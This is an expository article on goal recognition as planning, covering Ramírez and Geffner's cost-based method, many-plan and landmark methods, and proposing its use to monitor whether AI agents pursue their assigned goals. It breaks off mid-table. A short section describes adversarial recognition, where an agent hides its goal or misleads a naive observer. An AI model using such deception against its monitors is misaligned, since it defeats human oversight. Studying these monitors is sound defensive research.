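# Goal recognition as planning, and its use for auditing AI agents

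## What goal recognition is and the planning ideas it uses

Goal recognition is the task of inferring an agent's goal from some of its actions. Suppose a cook fills a pot with water and sets it to boil, and an observer has to infer whether the cook is making pasta or an egg. Both dishes begin this way, so the observer cannot tell yet. *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning* (Meneguzzi and Pereira, 2021) lists the components of such an inference: a set of hypotheses about the goal, a model of how the environment changes, and a sequence of observations. In this example, the hypotheses are pasta and egg, the model is some knowledge of how cooking works, and the observations are the two actions so far.

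*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) gives two examples of how an inferred goal can be used. A user interface can offer the right command once the user's aim is clear, and an intrusion detection system can choose countermeasures that suit the attacker's plan. The observed agent may also be an AI system whose operator has assigned it a goal and wants to know whether it is pursuing that goal or another. Auditing AI agents this way is a proposal, not an established practice, and its prospects depend on how goal recognisers work and on the assumptions behind them.

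### The vocabulary of planning

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that computes sequences of actions leading from a given situation to a desired one. Goal recognition as planning uses the same way of describing the world. A planner works with facts, which are statements that are either true or false at any moment. A state is the set of facts true at one moment, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. The initial state of the kitchen contains three facts: the pot is empty, the pasta is dry, and the egg is raw.

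An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, effects, which are the facts it makes true or false, and a cost. The kitchen example needs only four actions, with invented costs in minutes.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fill pot | pot empty | water in pot | pot empty | 1 |
| heat pot | water in pot | water boiling | – | 8 |
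| boil pasta | water boiling, pasta dry | pasta cooked | pasta dry | 10 |
| boil egg | water boiling, egg raw | egg cooked | egg raw | 7 |

A goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end. Any state with cooked pasta satisfies the goal "pasta cooked", regardless of the egg's state. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when it is taken and the final state contains the goal. Filling the pot, heating it and boiling the pasta is a plan for pasta that takes 1 + 8 + 10 = 19 minutes. Boiling an egg first and then the pasta is also a plan for pasta, but it takes 26 minutes. An optimal plan has the lowest cost of any plan for its goal, so the optimal cost is 19 minutes for the pasta and 16 for the egg.

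In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) write a planning problem as P = ⟨F, I, A, G⟩, where F is the set of facts, I the initial state, A the set of actions and G the goal. Each action a has a precondition list Pre(a), an add list Add(a) and a delete list Del(a). Taking a in state s removes the facts in Del(a) and then adds those in Add(a), which gives the state (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a). The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions. When every action costs 1, as in many test problems, the optimal plans are the shortest ones.

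This way of writing problems is called STRIPS, after a planner that Fikes and Nilsson published in 1971. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a later file format that most planning software reads and that can express everything in the table for the kitchen example. Pereira (2020), in *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*, notes that such representations often separate the domain model, meaning the possible facts and actions, from the initial state and the goal. This is useful for recognition because a recogniser can keep one domain model and rerun the planner, changing only the goal from pasta to egg.

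A sensible agent avoids plans that cost more than they need to, so, as Ramírez and Geffner observe, costs also carry implicit information about how probable each action is. A recogniser that relies on this makes the rationality assumption that the agent prefers lower-cost plans for its goal.

Finding an optimal plan is much harder than finding a decent one. To make the search manageable, planners use heuristics, which are quick estimates of the remaining cost. A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates that cost. In the pasta example, a crude heuristic that counts only the final boiling would estimate 10 minutes from the start, which is below the true 19. Search algorithms such as A* guarantee an optimal plan when their heuristic is admissible. Faster planners give up that guarantee.

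### Activities, plans and goals

Researchers have used the same name for several tasks. Mirsky, Keren and Geib (2026) distinguish these tasks by their inputs and outputs in the conference tutorial *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)*.

Activity recognition takes noisy sensor data and labels each stretch of time. In a kitchen, it might turn camera footage into "filling a pot" and then "heating a pot". Goal recognition takes an ordered sequence of these activity labels and produces a label for the goal, perhaps with a probability. This is hard mainly because a single action can be evidence for several goals at once. Plan recognition takes the same sequence and produces a structure showing, for example, that the cook is making pasta, has dealt with the water, and still has to do the noodles and the sauce.

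Researchers have never quite settled on how to use the terms "plan recognition" and "goal recognition". In *What's the Context?*, a survey of the field's assumptions, Masters and Vered point out that Ramírez and Geffner put "plan recognition" in their title but solved goal recognition. Masters and Vered want the terms kept apart because a recogniser that has found the plan has usually found the goal too, but one that has found the goal has not always found the plan. For example, two people can walk to the same station by different streets.

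Goal recognisers usually take actions that have already been labelled as input. Albrecht and Stone leave activity recognition, the step that labels them, out of their survey and assume that the observer can identify each action. If camera software mistakes rinsing a pot for filling it, the recogniser will use an action that never took place. Masters and Vered reserve the word "noise" for such errors and object to also using it for wasteful actions that the agent really took.

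Inverse reinforcement learning is a related method that infers a reward function from behaviour. This function gives states or actions a numerical score, which the behaviour appears to maximise. A goal recogniser of the kind described here instead takes the costs as given and chooses among listed goals.

### From plan libraries to domain models

Researchers studied goal recognition before they linked it with planning. Mirsky and colleagues trace the work to Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson, who in 1978 defined plan recognition as taking in an actor's sequence of actions, inferring the goal, and arranging the actions into a structure of goals and subgoals. For the next three decades, most researchers wrote that structure by hand in a plan library, a collection of the ways to reach each goal, prepared in advance. A plan library is usually a hierarchy, with goals at the top, partial plans below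 them and observable actions at the bottom.

*Generalized Plan Recognition* (Kautz and Allen, 1986) gave the approach its logical form. In the extract that Mirsky and colleagues reprint, making a pasta dish involves at least three steps (make noodles, boil them, make a sauce), and the noodles must remain noodles while they are boiled. Fettuccine marinara is a special case with a specific noodle and sauce. To explain a cook's actions, the method finds the smallest set of top-level plans that covers them all. Marinara sauce alone could be part of a pasta dish or chicken marinara. If the cook also makes fettuccine, a single dish explains both actions, so the method selects that explanation over two separate meals.

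Mirsky and colleagues note that this preference is a bias, since people do sometimes cook two things at once. The original theory also had no probabilities for weighing one explanation against another. Charniak and Goldman addressed this in 1993 by building Bayesian networks (graphs of linked probabilities) from the library, with a prior probability for each high-level plan, as Albrecht and Stone describe.

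Probabilities do not help with a plan that is missing from the library. Suppose the library's only recipe for boiling water is to fill a pot and heat it, but the cook boils the water in an electric kettle and then pours it into the pot. No recipe contains these actions, so the recogniser has no explanation, or a wrong one, for behaviour that any human watcher would understand. Albrecht and Stone note that a library is tedious to specify and may still be incomplete. Pereira adds that the modeller has to encode the whole space of plans beforehand.

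With a domain model, the modeller writes actions instead of recipes. Adding the kettle takes three actions: fill kettle (1 minute), boil kettle (3) and pour into pot (1). The planner combines these with the existing actions and finds that pasta now takes 15 minutes instead of 19, and an egg 12 instead of 16, so using the kettle becomes the expected way to make either. If soup is later added to the candidate goals, the planner can use the same three actions for it. The modeller still has to know that kettles exist, because goal recognition can't account for a kettle that is missing from the model, just as it can't account for one missing from a plan library.

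Ramírez and Geffner call this "planning in reverse" because a planner looks for actions that achieve a goal, while the recogniser looks for goals that explain the actions. They replace the library of stored plans with the optimal plans that a planner can compute for each candidate goal. Masters and Vered credit Baker and colleagues (2009) and Pattison and Long (2010) with reaching the same idea independently.

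The older, library-based method still has some advantages. Pereira reports that library-based recognisers are fast and accurate even when some actions go unseen. A hand-built model can also include things people do that make no sense. Mirsky and colleagues single out a 1997 physics tutoring system by Conati and colleagues because it explicitly represented students' incorrect plans, which a planner searching for an optimal solution would never produce. A modeller can also translate a library into STRIPS, provided that no plan in it contains itself, and then use it with the planning-based method.

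### What the watched agent does about being watched

Recognisers are also built on different assumptions about how the agent responds to being watched. In keyhole recognition, the agent acts as if nobody were watching, because it does not know or does not care that someone is. In intended recognition, the agent tries to make its goal easy to recognise. In adversarial recognition, it tries to keep the watcher from recognising its goal. Pereira calls this "obstructed" recognition, and Masters and Vered call it "deceptive", a term they use for both hiding a goal and implying a false one.

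The same action can mean different things in each case. For example, suppose the cook sets a box of pasta on the counter before touching the pot. A watcher who assumes the keyhole case takes the box as ordinary evidence for pasta. If the cook is trying to be understood, the evidence is stronger, because putting the box in plain view so early has no other purpose. If the cook wants the egg to be a surprise, the cook may have put the box there to mislead the watcher.

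Keyhole recognition is the default. Albrecht and Stone found that the vast majority of methods assume it, and Masters and Vered treat a paper as assuming it unless the paper states otherwise. But this is the observer's assumption, and it may not be true of the agent. Research on deceptive planning exploits this by supposing a naive observer who always believes that the agent takes no notice of being observed.

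### How to score a recogniser

Researchers test a recogniser by picking a true goal, generating a plan for it, giving the recogniser some of the plan's actions, and checking which goals it returns. A recogniser that ranks goals by probability returns the most probable goal, or several goals if they tie for the highest probability.

The simplest score is the hit rate, which is the share of test problems in which the true goal is among those returned. Papers often report it as accuracy. The hit rate alone can't show that a recogniser is useful, because one that ignores the actions and returns every candidate goal scores 100 per cent without narrowing down the possibilities.

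Spread and precision help detect a recogniser that always returns all 20 candidate goals. Spread is the number of goals returned as equally most likely, averaged over the test problems. The ideal is 1, and this recogniser's spread is 20. Precision is the share of all returned goals that are true, which here is 1 in 20, or 5 per cent. A recogniser that picks one goal at random has a perfect spread of 1, but its hit rate falls to 5 per cent, and its precision is also 5 per cent. The two recognisers have learned equally little from the actions, and of the three measures, only precision is the same for both.

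Observability, the share of the agent's actions that the recogniser sees, is a test condition that readers need to know to interpret any score. Ramírez and Geffner ran their exact method at five levels of observability in four domains. In block-words, the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of about 20 English words. In the grid domains it moves towards a destination, and in logistics it delivers packages. The last five columns give the average number of goals returned.

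| Domain | Candidate goals | 10% seen | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| block-words | 20.3 | 10.3 | 3.71 | 2.08 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| grid-navigation | 11.3 | 2.03 | 1.25 | 1.14 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| IPC-grid+ | 6.5 | 2.01 | 1.23 | 1.21 | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| logistics | 10.0 | 2.45 | 1.27 | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.0 |

Ramírez and Geffner drew the observations in these tests from an optimal plan for the true goal. Their exact method keeps every goal that has an optimal plan containing the observations, so it always keeps the true one, and the hit rate is 100 per cent by construction. The only informative result is therefore the spread, which is the number of goals the method keeps. For block-words, the figures work out to a precision of about 10 per cent when a tenth of the actions are visible and about 81 per cent when all of them are.

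A method can also get a low spread by discarding goals it should keep. On block-words at 10 per cent, the fastest approximation that Ramírez and Geffner tried returned 7.81 goals on average, compared with 10.3 for the exact method. Of all the goals that either method returned, 16.8 per cent were kept by the exact method but dropped by the approximation, although nothing in the observations justified dropping them.

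Block-words is the hardest of the four because words share letters, so their plans share actions. Pereira gives a small example with the candidates RED, BED and SAD, in which the agent's fourth action puts block E on block D. RED and BED both require that action, while SAD requires A on D instead. The agent's last actions, which handle the R, distinguish RED from BED, so a recogniser that misses them can't tell which of those two words is the goal.

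It therefore matters which actions the recogniser sees, and the percentage doesn't show which ones they are. Ramírez and Geffner picked the visible actions at random from the whole plan, so a 10 per cent sample could include the last step. Someone watching an agent at work has seen only the beginning of its plan. In the original kitchen, the pasta plan has three actions, so a third of it is one action. One picked at random has a one in three chance of being "boil pasta", which reveals the goal, but the first is always "fill pot".

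## Scoring goals by what the observed actions cost

In the exact method that Ramírez and Geffner tested in 2009, a goal explains the observations if at least one optimal plan for it contains them in the order the recogniser saw them. The plan may contain other actions in between, because the recogniser may have missed some, and more afterwards, because the agent may not have finished. In the kitchen, the plan "fill pot, heat pot, boil pasta" contains the sequence "fill pot, boil pasta" but not "boil pasta, fill pot".

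A recognition problem is a triple ⟨P, 𝒢, O⟩, where P is a planning problem without its goal, 𝒢 is the set of candidate goals, and O = o₁, …, oₘ is the observation sequence. A plan satisfies O if some strictly increasing function f maps each observation index j to a plan step f(j) whose action is oⱼ. The solution is the set of all goals in 𝒢 that have an optimal plan satisfying O.

Only optimal plans count, so the definition treats the agent as perfectly rational. It also filters the list of goals without ranking those that pass. Checking it directly would mean going through every optimal plan for each goal, and there can be a great many. In an open grid with no diagonal moves, a destination five cells up and five across has 252 shortest paths.

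### Turning observations into goals

Ramírez and Geffner avoid that search by rewriting the planning problem so that an ordinary planner can answer the question. For each observed action a, they add a marker p_a, a new fact that starts false and becomes true once the plan has accounted for a. They also add a copy of a with the same cost, preconditions and effects, except that the copy also makes p_a true and requires the marker of the previous observed action. A planner can therefore collect the markers only in the observed order. If an action occurs twice in O, each occurrence gets its own name.

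The last change is to the goal. G becomes G′, which contains everything in G plus all the markers. A plan for G′ in the rewritten problem corresponds to a plan for G that contains the observations, and the reverse also holds. Since G′ asks for at least as much as G, it can never be cheaper. Writing c for the optimal cost, the test is then:

G explains O exactly when c(G′) = c(G).

Suppose the cook's observed actions are filling the pot and boiling an egg. The egg goal takes 16 minutes with or without the markers, so it passes the test. Pasta takes 19 minutes without the markers, but with them the plan must also include boiling an egg and takes 26 minutes, so the test excludes pasta.

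Ramírez and Geffner's example comes from Blocks World, a standard test domain in which a robot hand moves blocks one at a time. Six lettered blocks start in a tower that reads S, T, A, R, E, Y from top to bottom. The candidate goals are towers spelling "year", "yeast" and "tray". The hand can lift a block off another block or the table and put it down on either, and each action costs 1. The three observed actions are lifting T off A, lifting R off E, and picking T up from the table.

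All three words require the hand to lift T off A and R off E, so those two actions don't help identify the goal. Only "tray" requires picking T up from the table. "Year" has no T, and in "yeast" the T is the bottom block, which can stay on the table once it is there. In "tray" the T goes on top, so it has to stay on the table until the rest of the word is ready. Ramírez and Geffner give an optimal cost of 14 for each word. Adding the markers raises the cost of "year" and "yeast" above 14 and leaves that of "tray" unchanged, so "tray" is the only goal left. Counting by hand from the starting tower gives 16 for "tray", since T, A and R each have to move twice, S and E once, and every move takes two actions. The result is the same, because that 16-step plan already contains all three observed actions.

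The planner can shorten its search for a plan for G′ by dropping any partial plan whose cost so far, plus an admissible estimate of the remaining cost, exceeds c(G). Even so, on block-words at the lowest observability, the exact method took about 20 minutes per problem, while the fastest approximation took a third of a second.

The rewriting also handles other kinds of evidence. If the evidence is a fact rather than an action, such as steam above the pot, the modeller adds a dummy action that requires the fact and changes nothing else. If a camera would certainly have caught the cook using the kettle but did not, the modeller can delete the kettle actions from the domain model. Ramírez and Geffner also note that the observations can be partially ordered instead of forming a strict sequence.

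### One wasted step

The 2009 test fails when an agent is even slightly inefficient. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) shows this with an example called Noisy Walk. An agent starts in the middle of the bottom row of an 11 × 11 grid and heads for one of six cells, A to F. A horizontal or vertical step costs 1 and a diagonal step costs √2. The agent reaches E, but not by a shortest path. No optimal plan for any of the six cells contains its route, so the test rejects all six, including E.

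A single step can cause this because observations stay in the sequence. Once the agent has taken a step that lies on no shortest path to E, c(E′) is higher than c(E), and no later action can make them equal again. The test also ignores how much effort is wasted. Going up and then right instead of diagonally makes the path 0.59 longer, and the test treats that the same as a detour of ten steps. Real agents waste effort for many reasons, so a usable recogniser has to rank goals by how badly the actions fit.

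### The cost difference

The 2009 paper had already suggested weighting each goal by the rise in cost, c(G′) − c(G). The 2010 paper changes the baseline. It compares the cheapest plan that contains the observations with the cheapest plan that does not contain them:

Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, ¬O)

Here c(G, O) is the optimal cost of reaching G with a plan that satisfies O, and c(G, ¬O) is the optimal cost with a plan that does not. If Δ is positive, an agent pursuing G could have reached it at a lower cost by acting differently, whereas a negative Δ means that any plan that does not satisfy O would have cost more.

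Ramírez and Geffner describe a small case that shows why the baseline matters. An agent on a grid without diagonal moves takes one step up. The candidate goals are M, straight above it, and L and R, above it to either side. Suppose M is four cells up, L is three cells left and one up, and R is three cells right and one up. Each goal has an optimal plan that begins with the step up, so the rise in cost over the optimum is 0 for all three, and the 2009 weight is the same for each. But to reach M without that first step up, the agent would have to move sideways and later come back, which takes 6 steps instead of 4. It could reach L or R by going sideways first at no extra cost. So Δ is −2 for M and 0 for L and R.

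To get from costs to probabilities, Ramírez and Geffner assume a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from physics in which probability falls exponentially with cost:

P(O | G) = α · exp(−β c(G, O))
P(¬O | G) = α · exp(−β c(G, ¬O))

The constant β sets how strongly the agent prefers cheap plans. With β = 1, one extra unit of cost makes a plan about 2.7 times less probable, and with β close to 0, cost hardly matters. The agent either does or does not act as observed, so the two probabilities add up to 1. That fixes α and leaves

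P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β Δ)).

When Δ is 0, this likelihood is one half. It approaches 1 when every plan for the goal contains the observations, and 0 when none does. Bayes' rule then combines it with the prior P(G), the probability of the goal before any observation:

P(G | O) = P(O | G) P(G) / Σ P(O | H) P(H), with the sum running over all candidate goals H.

With β = 1 and equal priors, the example works out as follows.

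| Goal | Cost with the step up | Cost without it | Δ | P(O given goal) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 4 | 6 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| L | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The likelihoods add up to 1.88, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior. Raising β can't push M's posterior above 0.5, because the formula still gives an agent heading for L or R a 0.5 chance of going up first. The priors can outweigh the evidence. If M starts at 0.1 and L and R at 0.45 each, the step up raises M only to 0.16.

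The example also shows a drawback of the new method, which can rank an agent's true goal second even when the agent is perfectly efficient. Suppose the agent is going to L and goes up first. Its path is optimal, and the 2009 test would keep L on the list, but the 2010 formula ranks M first. Ramírez and Geffner consider this entirely reasonable, since M is the better predictor of the step.

The formula gives sensible rankings throughout the Noisy Walk. After six steps, the cost of reaching A is 7 + 3√2 (about 11.2) with the observed path and 1 + 5√2 (about 8.1) without it, so Δ is about 3.2. For C, Δ is about 0.8. With β = 1, the likelihoods are 0.04 for A and 0.30 for C, which makes C about seven and a half times as probable as A. A, B and C lead for the first three steps, C and D lead after step 7, and E alone leads after step 11.

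The 2010 paper also simplifies the rewriting. It gives each observed action an extra conditional effect instead of copying the action. This effect sets the action's marker if the preceding observation's marker is already true, so the last marker ends up true exactly when the plan contains the whole sequence. The recogniser gets c(G, O) by having the planner find a plan that reaches G with the last marker true, and c(G, ¬O) by having it find one that reaches G with that marker false. Any classical planner that supports conditional effects can solve both problems unmodified. Each goal takes two planner calls, so a list of 20 goals takes 40.

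### What the 2010 experiment found

Ramírez and Geffner tested the formula in six domains, with equal priors and every action costing 1. Block Words, logistics, and a grid with locked cells and keys came from their earlier work. They built the other three from published plan libraries: a hacker attacking servers, a student moving around a campus, and someone preparing breakfast, lunch or dinner. Each result is an average over 15 problems. The observed actions came from suboptimal plans in the campus and kitchen domains and from optimal plans in the rest.

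They compared an optimal planner with LAMA, a satisficing planner, which looks for a good plan without guaranteeing the best. They ran LAMA in a greedy mode, which stops at the first plan it finds, and an anytime mode, which keeps improving its plans until a time limit, here 240 seconds for the whole recognition problem. The results below are for Block Words, with 20 candidate words.

| Actions seen | Optimal: seconds | Optimal: hit rate | Optimal: spread | Anytime: hit rate | Anytime: spread | Greedy: seconds | Greedy: hit rate | Greedy: spread |
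|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,184 | 100% | 6 | 75% | 4.75 | 53 | 0% | 1.67 |
| 30% | 1,269 | 100% | 3.25 | 100% | 3 | 53 | 50% | 2 |
| 50% | 1,423 | 100% | 2.23 | 100% | 2.23 | 53 | 54% | 1.23 |
| 70% | 1,788 | 100% | 1.27 | 100% | 1.27 | 53 | 73% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 2,100 | 100% | 1.13 | 100% | 1.13 | 53 | 73% | 1.07 |

With exact costs, the true word was always among the most probable, and the spread fell from 6 to 1.13 as more actions became visible. At 50 per cent observability and above, the anytime mode matched these results in a fraction of the time. The greedy mode was much less reliable. At 10 per cent observability it returned fewer than two words on average and never the right one. This is no better than guessing, since picking that many words at random would succeed about 8 per cent of the time, or roughly once in 15 problems.

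The likely reason is that Δ is a small difference between two larger numbers. When only one action in a plan of about ten is observed, the true values of Δ for different words may differ by only a step or two, so overestimating either cost by two steps can reverse the ranking. Errors of that size are realistic. In the 2009 experiment, a suboptimal planner's plans for this type of problem averaged about 12 steps, while the optimal ones averaged 8.6.

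Greedy planning did far better in the hacker domain. With 15 candidate goals, it had a hit rate of 100 per cent at every level of observability and took 4 to 6 seconds per problem.

Exact costs did not guarantee a perfect hit rate either. At 10 per cent observability, the optimal planner's hit rate was 75 per cent on the grid, 90 per cent in logistics, 93 per cent on the campus and 88 per cent in the kitchen. The agent was following an optimal plan on the grid and in logistics, so the misses there have the same cause as with L and M, which is that another goal made the few visible actions more predictable. In the kitchen, the spread rose from 1.25 with a tenth of the actions visible to 1.47 with all of them, so more evidence did not narrow the list.

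These figures don't show whether the probabilities are accurate. With equal priors, the goal with the smallest Δ ranks first for any β, and the hit rate and spread depend only on which goals rank first. The experiment therefore supports the ranking, but it can't show that a goal with a posterior of 0.47 is the true one 47 per cent of the time. Anyone who wanted to raise an alarm at a certain probability would have to check the probabilities separately.

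### The plans that the formula leaves out

An agent can usually reach its goal in many ways, and a full calculation would take all of them into account. The probability of the observations given a goal is the sum of the probabilities of all the plans for that goal that contain them:

P(O | G) = Σ P(π | G), over the plans π for G that satisfy O.

Ramírez and Geffner derive their formula from this sum by assuming that the largest term dominates, so that the lowest-cost plan alone gives a good approximation. They also give a counterexample, in which G has four plans of equal cost and only one contains the observations. If the agent is equally likely to follow any of the four, the probability of the observations is one in four. The formula gives one half, because it uses only the difference in cost between the lowest-cost plan that contains the observations and the lowest-cost plan that doesn't,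 which is zero here.

The goal L in the grid example is such a case. A shortest path to L takes three steps left and one step up, in any order, so only one of the four shortest paths starts with the step up. An agent that picks at random among shortest paths would go up first a quarter of the time if heading for L or R, and always if heading for M. That gives posteriors of 0.67 for M and 0.17 for each of the others. The formula gives 0.5 for M and 0.25 for each of the others, even when β is so large that only shortest paths matter.

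The formula still ranks the goals correctly in this case, but in other cases it may not. If we add a goal three cells up and one cell left, three of its four shortest paths start with a step up. The first step is three times as probable for this goal as for L, yet the formula scores them equally. Ramírez and Geffner consider the approximation reasonable when low-cost plans are much more probable than high-cost ones and the best plans with and without the observations are unique or differ in cost. Open grids and kitchens with interchangeable steps often fail the second condition.

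The usual test sets are poorly suited to measuring how much this matters. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, point out that these sets treat each observation sequence as a separate problem, so they don't test whether a recogniser that finds a goal from one optimal plan also finds it from another. In an illustration with lettered blocks, they generated five plans for the same tower and hid half of the actions in each. A landmark-based recogniser found the right tower for only one of the five. Recognisers of this kind need less computation and do not compute Δ, so the result shows that the choice of plan can matter a great deal, but not how much it affects the cost difference.

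### Many plans and unreliable observations

*Plan Recognition as Planning Revisited* (Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea, 2016) replaces the single optimal plan with a large sample of plans and drops the requirement that a plan contain every observation. Under the 2010 formula, a goal has zero probability if no plan for it contains the whole sequence of observations, even if the only reason is one faulty sensor reading.

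Their second criticism is that the formula doesn't account for expected observations that are missing. In one of their grid examples, the few observed positions lie on an optimal path to B, so the 2010 formula gives B a probability of 0.65 and the true goal, A, only 0.35. But if the agent had been heading for B, the sensors should have picked it up in many other cells too, whereas only two expected sightings are missing for A.

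Sohrabi and colleagues therefore score each plan by its cost plus two penalties:

V(π) = cost(π) + b₁ · (missing observations) + b₂ · (noisy observations)

An observation is missing if the plan would have produced it and the sensors could have detected it, but the recogniser did not receive it. An observation is noisy if nothing in the plan accounts for it. The method uses observed facts rather than actions because sensors often detect only the effects of an action. In the experiments, b₁ was 2 and b₂ was 4.

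Suppose a kitchen camera reports water in the pot, a cooked egg and cooked pasta, but misses the boiling water. The plain pasta plan takes 19 minutes. Adding 2 for the missing observation (the boiling water) and 4 for the noisy one (the egg) gives V = 19 + 2 + 4 = 25. A plan that includes the egg takes 26 minutes and still has the missing observation, so V = 26 + 2 = 28. The plain pasta plan has the lower V, so the better explanation is that the cook made pasta and the camera was wrong about the egg.

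To find such plans, Sohrabi and colleagues rewrite the planning problem again. For each observation, the planner can either "explain" it at no cost, if the observed fact holds at that point in the plan, or "discard" it at a cost of b₂. Each ordinary action costs an extra b₁ for every detectable fact it produces that is not among the observations. A plan's cost in the rewritten problem therefore equals V. The planner can finish at any of the candidate goals, so one run covers them all, instead of two runs per goal.

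That run has to return many plans. One version uses a top-k planner to find the 1,000 lowest-cost plans. The other uses a diverse planner, which returned 50 plans that differed by a set minimum. Each plan gets a weight proportional to 1 − V(π)/ΣV, where the sum is over the sampled plans, and a goal's probability is the total weight of the plans that reach it. Four equally good plans each get a weight of 1/4, which is the correct result for the four-plan counterexample.

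This weighting is much flatter than the Boltzmann one. In a sample of 1,000 plans, a plan of average V has a weight of 0.999 before normalisation, and a plan twice as costly has 0.998. A goal's probability is then roughly its share of the sampled plans, and cost affects it mainly by influencing which plans the planner returns. Adjusting a constant in the formula can offset this.

The experiments covered four domains and more than 1,000 problems. In half of the test conditions, Sohrabi and colleagues inserted two random extra observations into sequences that averaged about 16 observations. The table gives the share of problems in which the true goal ranked first or tied for first, averaged over four levels of observability.

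| Domain | Candidate goals | Extra observations | 2010 formula | 1,000 cheapest plans | 50 diverse plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 20 | 0 | 40% | 16% | 48% |
| Intrusion | 20 | 2 | 27% | 9% | 39% |
| Campus | 2 | 0 | 98% | 89% | 51% |
| Campus | 2 | 2 | 93% | 80% | 56% |
| Kitchen | 3 | 0 | 75% | 86% | 79% |
| Kitchen | 3 | 2 | 7% | 36% | 64% |
| Grid | 5 | 0 | 88% | 96% | 48% |
| Grid | 5 | 2 | 1% | 32% | 36% |

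Two stray observations made the 2010 formula almost useless in the kitchen and on the grid. On the grid, it typically gave all five goals the same near-zero probability, which Sohrabi and colleagues counted as a failure. Sampling many plans did better on the grid, but its hit rate of about a third was still poor.

With clean observations, the 1,000 lowest-cost plans beat the formula in the kitchen and grid domains but did badly in the intrusion domain, where the planner ran out of time. The diverse planner was the most robust to noise, but in the campus domain, which has only two goals, it did about as well as chance. Sohrabi and colleagues' headline result is more favourable to the diverse planner, at 83 per cent compared with 59 for the 2010 formula. However, they count a success whenever the true goal has a probability above 0.05, which is easy to achieve with two or three candidates.

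The formula's 40 per cent in the intrusion domain is also far below the 100 per cent that Ramírez and Geffner reported in 2010. The later problems had more candidate goals, and some of the observations came from suboptimal plans. Sohrabi and colleagues suspect that the formula handles long sequences from such plans badly. Later comparisons with their own method also need some caution. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) used its own reimplementation, written with advice from Sohrabi, because the exact code was unavailable.

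### The price of calling a planner

Researchers still use two planning problems per goal. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) models an observer this way and converts the result into probabilities with a Boltzmann distribution. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026) apply the same weighting to tasks made of subtasks, giving a higher probability to lower-cost ways of breaking a task down.

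All of these methods rely on solving planning problems, which can be hard. As *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) notes, classical planning is PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, and rewriting the observations as goals does not make it easier. Sophisticated planners do well on many practical problems, but a modeller can't count on that in a new domain.

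Watching an agent while it works multiplies the computation, because each new action changes O and the recogniser must recompute Δ for every goal. At the speeds of the 2010 experiment, an observer who wanted exact rankings after each of 12 actions in Block Words would have waited roughly four to seven hours. Computers and planners have improved since then, but the number of planner calls still grows with the number of goals and the number of steps. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) used an adapted cost-based recogniser as a benchmark and found it highly accurate, but up to 30 times slower than the method the paper proposed. The slowdown was worst when the agent moved steadily away from most of the candidate goals, because the planner then had to find longer and longer plans for goals the agent was probably not pursuing.

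## Faster recognition with landmarks and distances

A monitor can only step in if it recognises the agent's goal before the agent reaches it. Recognisers that call a planner for every goal after every action are often too slow for this. Faster recognisers replace most of the planning with quicker calculations. Some count the facts that must hold at some point on the way to each goal, and others measure how much closer the agent has come to each goal.

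### Landmarks

A landmark is a fact or action that every plan for a goal must include. In the kitchen, "water boiling" is a landmark for both pasta and egg. Heating the pot is also a landmark until the modeller adds the electric kettle, which gives the cook another way to boil water.

In *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi extract landmarks with an algorithm that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2004. The algorithm works backwards from the goal. If the goal is cooked pasta, only "boil pasta" produces it, and that action requires boiling water, so "water boiling" becomes a candidate landmark. The algorithm then removes every action that boils water and tests whether the cook could still make pasta in a simplified version of the problem where facts never become false. If the goal still can't be reached, the candidate is a landmark. This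 test takes polynomial time. Finding every landmark is as hard as planning, so the algorithm finds only some of them.

The recogniser extracts the landmarks once, then tracks which ones the agent has achieved. A landmark counts as achieved if it holds in the initial state, or if it is a precondition or a positive effect of an observed action. Landmarks also have an order, so the recogniser can infer earlier landmarks even when the actions that achieved them are missing from the observations. If the only observed action is "boil pasta", it can infer that the cook filled the pot and boiled the water first.

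Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi turn these counts into two scores. A goal usually consists of several facts, or subgoals. The goal-completion score takes the share of landmarks achieved for each subgoal g and averages the shares:

h_gc(G) = (1/|G|) · Σ (achieved landmarks of g / all landmarks of g)

The uniqueness score gives more weight to landmarks that few candidate goals share. A landmark L that belongs to k of the candidate goals has the weight w(L) = 1/k, and the score is the achieved share of the total weight:

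h_uniq(G) = Σ w(L) over achieved landmarks of G / Σ w(L) over all landmarks of G

Their worked example uses the words RED, BED and SAD from earlier. At the start, E is on A, D is on B, and R and S stand alone on the table. The recogniser observes the agent lifting E off A and putting it on D. The accompanying table lists the landmarks for RED.

| Landmark for RED | Words that share it | Weight | Achieved |
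|---|---|---|---|
| R clear | RED | 1 | from the start |
| R clear and on the table, hand empty | RED | 1 | from the start |
| E clear and on A, hand empty | all three | 1/3 | from the start |
| D clear and on B, hand empty | all three | 1/3 | from the start |
| hand holding E, D clear | RED, BED | 1/2 | by an observed action |
| E on D | RED, BED | 1/2 | by an observed action |
| hand holding D | all three | 1/3 | no |
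| D on the table | all three | 1/3 | no |
| hand holding R, E clear | RED | 1 | no |
| R on E | RED | 1 | no |

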